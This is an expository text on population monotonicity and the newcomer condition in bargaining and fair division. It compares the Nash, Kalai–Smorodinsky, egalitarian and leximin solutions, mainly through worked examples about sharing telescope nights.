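The highest possible group guarantee is m/(m + n). If m identical groups share one telescope and n more identical groups join, each original group's share has to fall from 1/m to 1/(m + n). The Nash solution achieves this guarantee. In units where everyone's new utility is 1, the original parties' old utilities add up to at most m + n, so they average at most (m + n)/m. Each original party's ratio of new to old utility is the reciprocal of its old utility. The average of these reciprocals is at least the reciprocal of the average old utility, which is at least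 m/(m + n).

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has a group guarantee of only 1/(n + 1), because all the original parties can suffer the worst loss at once. For example, when B arrives needing both telescopes, A and C both fall to half the nights under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but only to two thirds under the Nash solution, which gives B one third. With ten original parties and one newcomer, the group guarantee is 0.91 under the Nash solution and 0.5 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

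An original party that fears losing the most should therefore prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. A party that is equally likely to end up in any of the original positions, and cares about its average percentage change, should prefer the Nash solution. However, the average can hide large individual losses. In the computer example, the ratios 0.42 and 1.58 average exactly 1, so the group measure shows no loss even though A has lost more than half its nights.

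Both measures also leave out what newcomers receive. A rule that gave newcomers nothing would have a perfect guarantee of 1, and only anonymity excludes it. The Nash solution leaves A and C with two thirds of the nights instead of half by giving B fewer. A high guarantee therefore gives existing parties a reason to accept a rule, but does not by itself show that the rule is fair to everyone.

### Opportunities and unequal changes

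Thomson's *Individual and collective opportunities* (1987) examines how much the original parties can gain when a newcomer joins. A large opportunity for gain can make a rule attractive to a party willing to take risks, but it is a defect from the standpoint of solidarity.

The Nash solution's advantage in opportunities applies to individual parties but not to the original parties as a group. In the proof above, 1/p and 1/q are the two parties' ratios, and step 3 shows that they add up to at most 2. In general, the m ratios add up to at most m, so their average is at most 1. The average is also at most 1 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, because no individual ratio is above 1. All three averages equal 1 when a newcomer's needs do not conflict with anyone else's and the original payoffs stay the same.

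This also limits how badly the Nash solution violates the newcomer condition. If one original party gains, the percentage losses of the other original parties must add up to at least its percentage gain. When C arrived in the original two-telescope example, A's nights rose by a third and B's fell by a third.

Chun and Thomson (1989), in *Bargaining solutions and relative guarantees*, measured this unevenness. They divided one original party's ratio by another's and looked for the smallest possible result. This minimum is 1 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, because all the original parties keep the same fraction of what they had. Under the Nash solution, with two original parties and one newcomer, it is 0.423/1.577, or about 0.27. It cannot be lower, because A has the smallest possible ratio and B the largest in the same example.

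This measure favours rules that spread the burden evenly, however heavy it is. The egalitarian solution gets a perfect score even when C's slow instrument reduces A's and B's payoffs from 50 to 0.98. Assessing both the size of the losses and their distribution also requires the ordinary guarantee. Of the three rules, only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does as well as possible on both measures.

### New creditors

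Harless applied guarantees to claims problems, in which a fixed sum is too small to pay everyone in full, as when a firm goes bankrupt. Each party claims a definite amount and can get no more than that. Every rule that economists take seriously in this setting satisfies population monotonicity, so the condition does not help to choose between the rules, but their guarantees can differ.

Two of these rules matter for Harless's results. The *constrained equal awards* rule gives each party the same amount, except that no party gets more than its claim. The *Talmud rule* does the same but caps each party at half its claim until all parties have reached that cap. It then divides any remaining money so that losses are as equal as possible, while leaving each party at least half its claim.

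Suppose a firm has 1,000 and owes 100 to each of ten creditors, so all of them can expect full payment. An eleventh creditor then appears with a valid claim to 1,000.

| Rule | Each original creditor | New creditor |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal awards | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Talmud | 50 | 500 |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ in the same way. Harless cites a 1993 result by Nir Dagan and Oscar Volij that the Nash solution becomes the constrained equal awards rule when we treat a claims problem as a bargaining problem. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution pays creditors in proportion to their claims, after capping each claim at the available sum. It too gives each original creditor 50 and the new one 500.

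The highest guarantees are the same as in bargaining, 1/(n + 1) for an individual and m/(m + n) for the group. Harless proved that constrained equal awards is the only consistent and *endowment continuous* rule with the highest group guarantee for all m and n. Endowment continuity means that a small change in the available sum changes the awards only slightly.

Many rules reach the highest individual guarantee. One family of rules equalizes awards until every creditor has a fraction θ of its claim, then equalizes losses. The Talmud rule has θ = 1/2, and constrained equal awards has θ = 1. Harless found that the individual guarantee in this family is the smaller of θ and 1/(n + 1), so every rule with θ of at least 1/2 reaches the maximum. Some rules outside the family also reach it, yet favour certain creditors once the available sum exceeds half the total claims. Reaching the highest individual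 guarantee therefore does not ensure that a rule treats creditors with equal claims equally.

If a rule for dividing a sum among k claimants is consistent and nobody's award rises when the sum shrinks, Harless shows that it has the highest individual guarantee if and only if each claimant gets at least 1/k of its claim or of the sum, whichever is smaller. The most a claimant could get is the smaller of its claim and the sum, so this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution's lower bound of 1/k of the ideal, applied to debts.

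Harless also considers what newcomers might object to. Suppose one creditor is owed 100 and the firm has 50. A second creditor arrives with a claim to 200, and the firm's assets also grow by 200, so the total shortfall is still 50. Constrained equal awards pays the first creditor in full and the second only 150, so the newcomer bears the entire shortfall. The Talmud rule pays 75 and 175, so each creditor loses 25.

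To measure this, Harless defines a *dual guarantee*, the smallest fraction of an original creditor's loss that can remain when newcomers arrive with enough money to cover their own claims. Its highest possible value is again 1/(n + 1), and the Talmud rule is the only consistent rule that reaches the maximum for both the ordinary and the dual guarantee. No similar result exists for bargaining problems in general. Creditors' losses are measured from their claims, but Harless finds no equally compelling point from which to measure bargainers' losses.

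## The waste that the newcomer condition requires

Thomson's two theorems require only weak Pareto optimality, so they allow a rule to deny one party a gain that would leave the others no worse off. They could not require full Pareto optimality, because no rule satisfies both that and population monotonicity when there are three or more potential parties.

### Why the two conditions conflict

In the observatory example, A uses only the first telescope, C uses only the second, and B needs both on the same night. Suppose the first telescope is now available for 200 nights and the second for 150, and A has staff for only 150 nights. Each group's utility is the number of nights it observes. Let F be a rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and population monotonicity.

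1. If only A and B apply, their nights can add up to at most 200, and neither can use more than 150. They are in identical positions, so F gives them 100 nights each.
2. If only B and C apply, their nights can add up to at most 150, so F gives them 75 each.
3. Now all three apply. Compared with step 1, C has joined, so A may get at most 100. Compared with step 2, A has joined, so B may get at most 75.
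4. A and B therefore use the first telescope on at most 175 nights. A could use the other 25 without taking anything from B or C, so the outcome is not Pareto optimal.

Giving up symmetry does not remove the conflict. Suppose first that both telescopes are available for 150 nights. Pareto optimality requires A and C to observe whenever B does not, so A and B together get 150 nights, the same total they would share without C. Neither may gain from C's arrival, so each must keep the same number of nights. The same reasoning applies to B and C when A arrives. B therefore gets the same number of nights against A alone as against C alone. The argument also works with A or C as the group that needs both telescopes, so each group's number of nights against one other group does not depend on which group that is. Any two of these three numbers add up to 150, so each is 75.

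The first telescope is now available for 200 nights again. B and C get 75 each without A, so they can get no more with A. Pareto optimality requires them to use all 150 nights on the second telescope, so they get exactly 75 each, and A gets the remaining 125 on the first. By population monotonicity, A must get at least 125 when it shares with B alone. But the feasible set for A and B is the same whichever of them needs both telescopes, so the same argument with their roles swapped gives B at least 125 too. Together they would need at least 250 nights on the first telescope, which has only 200.

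*Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* (2017) reports a similar conflict in a model where each person must receive a single connected piece of a cake. A rule is proportional if each of n people gets at least 1/n of the cake's value by their own estimate. In this model, no rule that is both proportional and Pareto optimal is population monotonic.

### What happens to the spare nights

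Suppose the second telescope is available for only 100 nights and A has enough staff to use the first on all 200. The egalitarian solution gives A and B 100 nights each. When C joins, B and C have only 100 nights between them, so the most that all three can gain equally is 50 nights each.

The leximin solution also raises everyone to 50, but then continues. B and C cannot both have more, so it holds them at 50 and raises A to 150. B gives up 50 nights to make room for C on the second telescope, and A gets those nights on the first.

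The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has a similar refinement that applies the leximin procedure to fractions of ideal utility. Driesen (2016), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, attributes this refinement to Imai (1983) and notes that it is always efficient, whereas the original solution is inefficient in a large class of problems.

| Rule | A and B | A, B and C | Idle nights on the first telescope after C joins |
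|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (100, 100) | (50, 50, 50) | 100 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (133.3, 66.7) | (100, 50, 50) | 50 |
| Leximin | (100, 100) | (150, 50, 50) | 0 |
| Lexicographic Kalai–Smorodinsky | (133.3, 66.7) | (150, 50, 50) | 0 |
| Nash | (100, 100) | (157.7, 42.3, 57.7) | 0 |

The first two rules prevent A from gaining, but only by leaving the first telescope idle. The other three use every night, and A gains under all of them.

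### The axioms behind leximin

Thomson and Lensberg proved in 1989 that the leximin solution is the only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, anonymity, consistency and individual monotonicity. For more than two parties, individual monotonicity means that a party does not lose when the feasible set grows but the combinations available to the others stay the same. Anyone who accepts these four axioms must therefore also accept A's gain.

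Driesen showed that without Pareto optimality, the theorem's other three axioms allow only *truncated leximin solutions*, which give each party its leximin payoff or a fixed cap, whichever is smaller. Driesen first proves that a lone party that could get at most x receives the smaller of x and some cap α. Consistency extends this to groups. If everyone else leaves with their agreed payoffs, the remaining party is alone, so its payoff must already have been the smaller of α and the most that the others' payoffs allowed.

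Thomson's truncated egalitarian solutions can have a different cap for each group, but here consistency forces the same cap on all groups. As with Thomson's rules, homogeneity requires the cap to be zero or infinite. This leaves only permanent disagreement and the leximin solution, and requiring every party to gain something excludes permanent disagreement. If we require scale invariance instead of homogeneity, permanent disagreement is the only rule left.

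Wasting some utility in this way does not restore population monotonicity. With a cap of 120 nights, A and B get 100 each before C arrives, and the three groups get (120, 50, 50) afterwards. The first telescope is idle for 30 nights, but A still gains 20 nights. A lower cap would prevent this gain, but not the gain in a similar problem with fewer nights, where no one would reach the cap. The egalitarian solution prevents such gains because it in effect sets a new cap for each problem, equal to what the worst-off party gets.

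### A related conflict in a fixed group

Efficiency also conflicts with a form of monotonicity that does not involve newcomers. Roth proved in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979) that for three or more parties, no rule satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and *restricted monotonicity*, which requires that no party lose when the feasible set grows and everyone's ideal utility stays the same. Restricted monotonicity can replace the stronger axiom of individual monotonicity in Kalai and Smorodinsky's two-party theorem, so the theorem has no direct extension to larger groups.

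Roth's proof compares two feasible sets. The first can be interpreted as two groups, A and B, sharing 100 nights on one telescope, while C runs an archive that benefits equally from every night of data, whichever group collects it. C's utility is therefore always the sum of A's and B's. Any Pareto optimal outcome uses all 100 nights, so C's utility is 100.

The second set contains all outcomes in which no party gets more than 100 and the three utilities add up to at most 200. Symmetry and Pareto optimality give each party 66.7. This set contains the first, and each party's ideal utility is 100 in both. Restricted monotonicity therefore requires that C get at least as much in the second set as in the first, but C's utility falls from 100 to 66.7.

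Roth then applied the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to the first set. Since all the ideal utilities are 100, the rule must give everyone the same amount. But C always gets as much as A and B together, so the only way to make all three equal is to give them nothing. The rule therefore selects the disagreement point, although every party could do better. Roth notes that the outcome would be weakly Pareto optimal if utility were disposable. If C could ignore half the data, the rule would select (50, 50, 50). This would still be inefficient, because C could have 100 without A or B getting less.

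### When utility cannot be thrown away

The proofs that the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are population monotonic rely on free disposal. Free disposal also allows these solutions to keep a party from gaining when it otherwise would. For example, the egalitarian solution keeps A at 50 nights while the first telescope is idle.

Sometimes nobody can hold that party back. Suppose A's instrument is a survey camera that no one can switch off and that records whenever B is not using the first telescope. With 200 nights on the first telescope and 100 on the second, A now gets exactly 200 minus B's nights. A and B can still agree on 100 each. When C joins, the worst-off group can get at most 50, and only the schedule (150, 50, 50) achieves this. A, an existing party, therefore gains 50 nights even though the aim was only to help the worst-off.

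The only schedule that keeps A at 100 gives B all 100 nights on the second telescope and C none. The groups could also limit A's expected nights by accepting some risk that the talks collapse, but this would reduce everyone's expected nights. Here, applying the newcomer condition strictly would harm the newcomer, whose claim was the reason for asking the others to make sacrifices. Similar cases can arise with any outcome that benefits several parties, such as a safety rule for an AI system that one stakeholder requests and another also benefits from.

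The condition can also require welfare to move in the wrong direction. *Fair Allocation Rules* explains that, in efficient divisions, whether goods can be thrown away makes no difference as long as everyone always wants more of them. It does matter when people can have too much. Suppose two colleagues must cover 60 hours of work between them and each would prefer 15. If a third joins, equal shares fall from 30 hours to 20, and both original colleagues are better off. Solidarity requires only that their welfare move in the same direction, so it permits this efficient gain.

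### Accepting the waste

One response to the conflict is to keep population monotonicity and accept that some benefits will go unused. *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* proposes this compromise, noting that the public may care less than economists do about full efficiency. Its rules give everyone connected pieces of equal value and make that value as large as possible. They are population monotonic and weakly Pareto optimal.

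However, the usual argument for helping the worst-off does not support the waste. Chen and Hooker object to criteria based only on the worst-off party, because under such criteria an outcome is no worse when other disadvantaged parties are pulled down to the same level. They prefer the lexicographic version and argue that Rawls's reasoning can be applied repeatedly, so that once the worst-off have as much as possible, the next worst-off can reasonably reject any arrangement that gives them less than they could have had.

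The waste is also hard to maintain. Under (50, 50, 50), A can ask to use the 100 idle nights, and B and C lose nothing by agreeing. To preserve the waste, an arbitrator would have to forbid this agreement purely because A had fewer nights before C arrived.

The egalitarian solution wastes more than necessary, though. Another rule gives each party the smallest payoff it would get from the leximin solution in any group formed from the parties present. A would get 200 nights on its own, 100 with B, 200 with C and 150 with both, so its payoff is 100. B and C get 50 each. This outcome, (100, 50, 50), leaves 50 nights idle, compared with 100 under the egalitarian solution.

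This rule is anonymous. It is also population monotonic, because a newcomer only adds groups to the comparison, which cannot raise anyone's minimum. Its payoffs are feasible, because no one gets more than the leximin solution gives them in the full group, and free disposal allows them to get less. The rule is weakly Pareto optimal, because everyone gets at least the largest equal gain.

The leximin solution is not continuous. If each of A's nights disturbed the second telescope very slightly, A could no longer have extra nights without some loss to B or C. The leximin solution would then select equal gains, and A would drop from 100 nights to about 50. The egalitarian solution would barely change. Requiring continuity therefore accounts for part of the waste, and anyone who can accept such jumps can use the leximin solution to satisfy the newcomer condition with less waste.

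### Accepting some violations

Another response is to insist on efficiency and tolerate gains like A's, perhaps on the ground that they will usually be small. *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare* (2019) gives an example of a small gain, in which each agent can use one item and the total value can be redistributed among the agents. A lexicographic rule first gives two agents a utility of 9 each. After a third agent arrives, the first agent gets 9.5, a gain of less than 6 per cent, and the second gets 8.5.

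No efficient and symmetric rule can keep every violation that small. In the example at the start of this section, with 200 and 150 nights, suppose that B gets 85.7 nights when all three groups are present. That is 14.3 per cent more than the 75 it would get with only C present. A gets 114.3 nights, which is 14.3 per cent more than the 100 it would get with only B present. Giving B more nights increases B's gain, and giving it fewer increases A's, so some group must gain at least 14.3 per cent from another's arrival. If both limits of 150 nights were 124 instead, this minimum would be almost 24 per cent.

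Some rules can allow much larger gains, and under the leximin solution the gain has no upper limit. Suppose calibration for each of B's nights ties up the first telescope for ten nights, and the first telescope is available for 1,100 nights and the second for 100. A and B get 100 nights each. When C joins, B falls to 50, which frees 500 nights on the first telescope, and A rises to 600. Under the Nash solution, one of two original parties can never gain more than 58 per cent when a single newcomer arrives. Someone who wants efficiency and will accept limited violations therefore has a reason to prefer the Nash solution to leximin.

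One could instead weaken the condition for rules that allow several outcomes. *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* (2015) requires only that, for each division the rule allowed before a newcomer arrived, the rule now allow at least one that makes none of the original parties better off. In bargaining, a rule that allows every Pareto optimal outcome meets this weaker condition. The original parties can keep their old agreement while the newcomer takes whatever is left, and the result is efficient. But the arbitrator must then choose among outcomes, including some that give the newcomer nothing. If the arbitrator always chooses by a fixed rule, the original conflict returns.

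### Restricting the problems

The conflict disappears if no party can ever gain without another losing. Every weakly Pareto optimal outcome is then fully Pareto optimal. Driesen notes that the egalitarian and leximin solutions coincide on such problems, so equal gains are both efficient and population monotonic. This is true of the single telescope, where any night that A gives up can go to B, but not of the two telescopes, where C has no use for A's spare nights on the first.

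This restriction doesn't always help much. In the case with 200 and 100 nights, suppose that every 500 idle nights on the first telescope free enough staff time to open the second for one more night. Equal gains now give each group 50.1 nights, and the outcome is Pareto optimal, so it no longer counts as wasteful. But it is hardly easier to defend than before, because A gives up about 100 nights so that B and C can each have a tenth of a night more.

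Whether Pareto optimality conflicts with population monotonicity can also depend on what the parties are dividing and how they may divide it. When each agent can use one item, *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare* credits Hervé Moulin with showing in 1992 that the Shapley value, which pays each agent its average contribution over all orders of arrival, is population monotonic. The cake-cutting research found the conflict only after requiring connected pieces. In an earlier model without that requirement, the rule that maximizes the product of values is both Pareto optimal and population monotonic.

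When items are indivisible, whether a rule is population monotonic depends on how agents value the items. *Weighted Fair Division with Matroid-Rank Valuations* (2023) considers agents for whom each additional item adds either one unit of utility or nothing, and an item never adds more to a bundle after the bundle has grown. For these agents, a family of rules based on concave functions of utility is population monotonic. If items can have any values and an agent's utility is their sum, maximizing the Nash product violates population monotonicity under every tie-breaking rule.

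## Dividing goods among arriving and departing parties

Thomson's theorems also cover feasible sets that could not come from dividing goods. When an arbitrator only divides goods, the Nash solution satisfies the newcomer condition if there is one good, or if there are many and the parties can readily substitute one for another. It can violate the condition when a party needs several goods together.

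### One divisible good

Suppose the parties share a fixed amount of one divisible good, such as nights on a telescope. Party i gets utility uᵢ(xᵢ) from an amount xᵢ. This utility is zero when the party receives nothing, rises with the amount, and is concave, so each extra unit adds no more than the one before it.

Maximizing the product of utilities is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms. At the maximum, moving a little of the good from one party to another cannot raise this sum, so the ratio uᵢ′(xᵢ)/uᵢ(xᵢ) equals the same number λ, the good's common marginal value, for every party. The ratio measures the percentage increase in party i's utility from a little more of the good. It falls as the party receives more, because uᵢ rises and uᵢ′ does not rise.

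When a newcomer takes some of the good, the original parties have less in total, so at least one of them gets less and its ratio rises. Since all the ratios equal λ, they all rise, and every original party gets less than before. The Nash solution is therefore population monotonic when there is one good.

For example, suppose A's utility is x, its number of nights, and B's is √y, where y is B's number of nights, because B's first few nights are the most useful. The ratios are 1/x and 1/(2y), so A gets 66.7 of 100 nights and B gets 33.3. One more night would raise either group's utility by λ, which is about 1.5 per cent. If C then joins and values nights as A does, A gets 40 nights, B gets 20 and C gets 40, and λ rises to 2.5 per cent.

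In *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988), Chun and Thomson applied several bargaining solutions to the division of goods. They found that the Nash solution satisfies the newcomer condition with one good, but not with two or more. If the supply grows while the same two parties remain, neither loses under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when there is one good, but one of them can lose when there are two or more.

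### Why a second good matters

The two-telescope example is a division of two goods, one unit of time on each telescope. A wants only the first good, B needs both in equal amounts, and the newcomer C wants only the second. C's arrival raises A's share from 1/2 to 2/3.

The proof for one good does not work here because each good now has its own marginal value, p₁ for the first and p₂ for the second. A's ratio, 1/x, must equal p₁. B needs both goods for each unit of utility, so 1/y = p₁ + p₂. For C, 1/z = p₂.

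| | p₁ | p₂ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before C arrives | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| After C arrives | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

C makes the second telescope scarce, which raises the combined value of the two goods from 2 to 3. But B then uses less of both, so time on the first telescope becomes less valuable. A needs only the first telescope, so A gains.

Suppose instead that B can use the goods interchangeably. A single telescope has 100 spring nights and 100 autumn nights. A can use only spring nights, C can use only autumn nights, and B finds them equally good. Without C, the Nash solution gives A all the spring nights and B all the autumn nights. When C arrives, each group gets 66.7 nights. B loses autumn nights to C and is partly compensated with a third of A's spring nights. C's arrival again affects A, but this time it hurts both A and B.

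### When values add up

In the two-season example, values are *additive*, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its parts, so the value of a night does not depend on which other nights a group has. Most research on cake-cutting makes this assumption. A "cake" is any divisible resource whose parts people value differently, such as land or broadcasting time.

The Nash solution is population monotonic when people can receive scattered pieces of a cake. *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* proves this for additive values by moving slices back, one at a time, from people who have gained to people who have lost. The marginal values used above give a shorter proof. Let vᵢ(H) be the value of a slice H to person i, and Vᵢ the value of everything i receives.

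1. In a Nash division, whoever holds a slice gains proportionally at least as much from it as anyone else would. If i holds H, then vᵢ(H)/Vᵢ ≥ vⱼ(H)/Vⱼ for every other person j. Otherwise, moving a little of H to j would raise the product.
2. Suppose that someone leaves and some of the others end up with less. Let L be the people whose totals have fallen by the largest proportion, to a fraction r of what they were.
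3. Take any slice that a member of L held before. That person's ratio has grown by a factor of 1/r. Everyone outside L has a ratio that grew by less or fell, so the slice must still belong to someone in L.
4. The members of L therefore have, between them, everything they had before, yet each is worse off. They could all gain by going back to their old pieces, so the new division cannot maximize the product.

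The third step needs additivity because it assumes vᵢ(H) is the same before and after the departure. B values time on the first telescope only in combination with time on the second, so the value of that time to B changes when C arrives or leaves.

More generally, the paper shows that under additive values, any rule that maximizes the sum of a concave function of people's values satisfies the newcomer condition, including the rule that maximizes the plain sum. The condition therefore does little to favour one of these rules over another. Among those that determine everyone's value uniquely, only the Nash solution is proportional, giving each of n people at least 1/n of the cake's value to them, and also ensures that nobody loses when the cake grows.

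The leximin versions of the other two solutions each fail one of these requirements. The egalitarian version equalizes amounts of value, which can leave someone with less than 1/n of their total. The Kalai–Smorodinsky version equalizes fractions of each person's total and can hurt someone when the cake grows. Suppose A and C each have 100 nights that nobody else can use, and another 100 nights suit A, B and C equally. Equal fractions give B 60 of the shared nights. If 1,000 more nights become available that only A and C can use, their totals rise and B's share falls to 52 nights. The Nash solution gives B all 100 shared nights in both cases.

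Additivity is effectively lost when each person must receive one unbroken piece. Suppose A can use the telescope only in January, while B's time there is worth 6 in January, 1 in February and 2 in March. Without C, the largest product gives A three quarters of January and B everything after that. C then arrives and can use only February. B can no longer have a piece that includes time in both January and March, and the largest product now gives A all of January, C all of February and B all of March. C's arrival has helped A, even though each month's value to B is the same as before. This division is not proportional, because B gets only 2 of the 9 units that the three months are worth to it. However, *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* proves that, with unbroken pieces, no rule that is both proportional and Pareto optimal can satisfy the newcomer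 condition. It also finds that all methods based on "I cut, you choose" violate the condition.

### A test for other feasible sets

Chakrabarty, Goel and colleagues, in *Submodularity Helps in Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, give an exact test for problems in which every constraint limits the total utility of some group of parties. Let v(S) be the most that the members of S can get in total. The function v is *submodular* if

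v(S) + v(T) ≥ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T)

for any two groups S and T. In other words, a party adds less to the possible total when it joins a larger group. Chakrabarty and colleagues prove that the Nash solution satisfies the newcomer condition for every subgroup and every disagreement point exactly when v is submodular.

With two telescopes, A and B can get at most 1 between them, as can B and C. All three can get 2 if B gets nothing, and B alone can get 1. Submodularity requires the first two totals to add up to at least as much as the last two. Since 1 + 1 is less than 2 + 1, v is not submodular. With two seasons, each of these four totals is 200 nights, so the inequality holds.

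The test also applies to computer networks. If users download different files from one server through shared cables, v is submodular and no user gains when another joins. If three or more users each need to send data to every point of the network, v may not be submodular. When it isn't, the theorem guarantees a violation for some subgroup and disagreement point, but not necessarily for the ones an arbitrator faces.

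### Freedom from envy

A division is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have another person's bundle. One way to achieve this is to give everyone an equal share of every good and let them trade at market prices. Everyone then has the same budget, so each person could have bought anyone else's bundle.

*The walrasian mechanism from equal division is not monotonic...* (Chichilnisky and Thomson, 1987) shows that this market violates the newcomer condition. When doubling a bundle always doubles its utility, the market and the Nash solution give the same outcome, so the two telescopes are an example here too. Before C arrives, A and B each own half the time on each telescope. A cannot sell its half of the second, because B has no use for more than its own half. After C arrives, each group owns a third of the time on both. A swaps its third of the second telescope for C's third of the first, which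 raises A's share of the first from 1/2 to 2/3.

The market justifies A's gain better than the product of utilities alone does, because A profited from a voluntary exchange of something it owned. But this assumes that A was entitled to an equal share of a telescope it could not use. If only groups that can use a telescope have a claim to it, A had nothing to sell.

In this case, a division can be efficient and envy-free without A gaining, for example if all three groups get 1/2. Such alternatives are scarcer in larger populations. *Fair Allocation Rules* reports a 2004 theorem by Kim that no efficient and envy-free rule is population monotonic. The proof needs at least eight people. A related result by Moulin suggests why the number of people matters. With a continuum of people whose tastes are diverse enough, the market outcomes are the only efficient and envy-free ones, so such a rule cannot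 avoid the market's violations. Kim also found that the conflict persists under a much weaker requirement, which only limits how far one person's bundle can exceed another's in every good.

Kim's proofs use people who, like B, need goods in almost fixed proportions. The market does satisfy the condition if people buy more of every good when their budgets grow, and if a rise in one good's price never reduces demand for the others. The conflict is therefore more serious for processors and memory, which a program needs together, than for nights in different seasons.

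Someone who cares more about the newcomer condition can give up freedom from envy instead. *Fair Allocation Rules* describes an efficient rule that makes everyone indifferent between their own bundle and the same fraction of all the goods. Everyone likes their bundle at least as much as an equal share, and the rule is population monotonic if people always want more of every good. When doubling a bundle doubles its utility, the rule is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, since each person's ideal is to have everything.

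The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution causes envy if a fourth group, D, joins the example with two seasons. Like C, D can use only autumn nights. B could use all 200 nights and each of the others only 100, so the solution gives B 80 nights and the others 40 each. B's nights include 60 in spring, which A would prefer to its own 40. The Nash solution gives every group 50 nights, and no group envies another. It is hard to defend giving B twice as many nights as A merely because B is more flexible.

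### Houses, cars and money

Similar conflicts arise when people divide indivisible objects along with some money, as heirs might divide a house, a car and a bank balance. Alkan (1994), in *Monotonicity and envyfree assignments*, considered problems in which each person gets at most one object. These problems always have an efficient and envy-free division, and usually have several.

Alkan measured the value of a bundle to a person by the amount of money alone that the person would like as much as the bundle. Suppose the objects are desirable and the heirs choose the efficient and envy-free division that makes the smallest value any of them receives as large as possible. If another heir arrives, some efficient and envy-free division makes none of the original heirs better off. If the heirs instead choose the efficient and envy-free division that minimizes the largest amount of money attached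 to any object, and one of them then leaves, some efficient and envy-free division makes none of the others worse off.

These can be two different divisions, so heirs who do not know whether someone will arrive or leave may be unable to prepare for both. Alkan also found that there may be no envy-free division that satisfies the condition when two people arrive or leave at once.

### Newcomers who bring resources

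If C brings a telescope as well as a claim, A and B could keep their old agreement and let C work alone, so neither should lose from C's arrival. This requirement reverses the direction of the newcomer condition.

Economists usually study this case with a *transferable utility game*, which specifies how much money v(S) each group S can earn without outside help. In *Population monotonic allocation schemes for cooperative games with transferable utility*, Yves Sprumont asked when it is possible to divide v(S) among the members of every group S so that no member's payoff falls when the group grows. Such a set of divisions is called a *population monotonic allocation scheme*.

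A population-monotonic allocation scheme always exists for a *convex* game, in which a party adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. One such scheme puts all the potential parties in a fixed order and gives each member of a group what it adds to the members ahead of it. When a newcomer joins, the payoffs of those ahead of it stay the same, and the payoffs of those behind it cannot fall because they now add to a larger group.

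A scheme may not exist when newcomers compete with some of the existing parties. *Encouraging the grand coalition in convex cooperative games* (2007) gives Sprumont's example of a four-player game that has no scheme. Two players own a left glove each, and the other two own a right glove each. A pair of gloves is worth 1, and a single glove is worth nothing.

1. Suppose a scheme exists, and consider one left-glove owner with both right-glove owners. They can make one pair, so they have 1 to divide.
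2. The left-glove owner could earn 1 with either right-glove owner alone. When the other one joins, neither of the original two may lose, so the newcomer gets nothing. This applies whichever right-glove owner joins second, so both get nothing and the left-glove owner gets 1.
3. When the fourth player joins, the left-glove owner must still get at least 1. By the same reasoning, so must each of the other three. But four gloves are worth only 2.

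A newcomer who brings resources does not always benefit everyone else. For example, a second seller of right gloves helps buyers but hurts the first seller. *Fair Allocation Rules* notes that in ordinary markets too, when traders bring their own goods, a change in who takes part can help some of the others and hurt the rest.

Protecting existing parties can also conflict with equality. Suppose A can earn 60 alone, while B and C can earn nothing alone and 10 together. A and either of the others can earn 80 together, and all three can earn 120. Equal shares would give everyone 40, but A would do better on its own. *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints* (Dutta and Ray, 1989) proposes making payoffs as equal as possible while respecting what groups could earn by themselves. In this example, A gets 60 and B and C get 30 each. Without C, A would get 60 and B would get 20,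 so C's arrival helps B and leaves A's payoff unchanged.

*Population monotonicity and egalitarianism* (Dietzenbacher and Doğan, 2025) identifies the largest class of games in which a rule can satisfy both an equality condition and the reversed newcomer condition, that nobody loses when players enter. The equality condition requires the rule to choose a division in the *core*, the set of divisions in which no group gets less than it could earn alone, such that no single transfer from a richer to a poorer player leads to another division in the core. The class includes all convex games and some others, and the Dutta–Ray solution is the only rule on it that satisfies both conditions.

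This result is striking because it derives a form of equality from efficiency and a guarantee to existing players. But it depends on applying one rule to the whole class of games. On convex games alone, other rules also meet both conditions. For example, one rule pays players in a fixed order, and the Shapley value averages such payments over all orders, so it treats identical players identically.

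### Arrivals one at a time

Most of the rules above require recalculating the whole division whenever someone arrives. In a computing cluster, this could mean interrupting every running program. *No Agent Left Behind* (Kash, Procaccia and Shah, 2013) studies systems that can give a user more resources over time but never take any back. The number of users who will eventually arrive is known in advance, but what they will need is not. Each user needs processor time and memory in fixed proportions.

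When k of n users have arrived, Kash and colleagues treat them as together entitled to k/n of each resource. An efficient system should divide that share so that none of these users can be made better off without hurting another. Kash and colleagues proved that with at least two resources and three users, no system can always be efficient in this sense and also prevent envy.

Suppose there are three users. User 1 needs nine times as large a share of the processor time as of the memory, and user 2 needs the reverse. Once these two have arrived, efficiency requires that together they use at least two thirds of the processor time or of the memory. If each had less than 3/5 of the resource it needs most, together they would use less than 3/5 + 1/15 = 2/3 of each resource. So one of them, say user 1, has at least 3/5 of the processor time. If user 3 has the same needs as user 1, it can get at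 most 2/5 of the processor time, and envies user 1.

Kash and colleagues' main mechanism, Dynamic DRF, keeps efficiency but allows some envy. When the kth of n users arrives, it raises the lowest shares together until the users present hold a total of k/n of some resource. In the example, user 1 starts with 1/3 of the processor time. When user 2 arrives, both get 3/5 of the resource they need most, and user 3 later gets 1/3. User 1's gain from the second arrival doesn't violate the newcomer condition, because each arrival releases another third of the resources.

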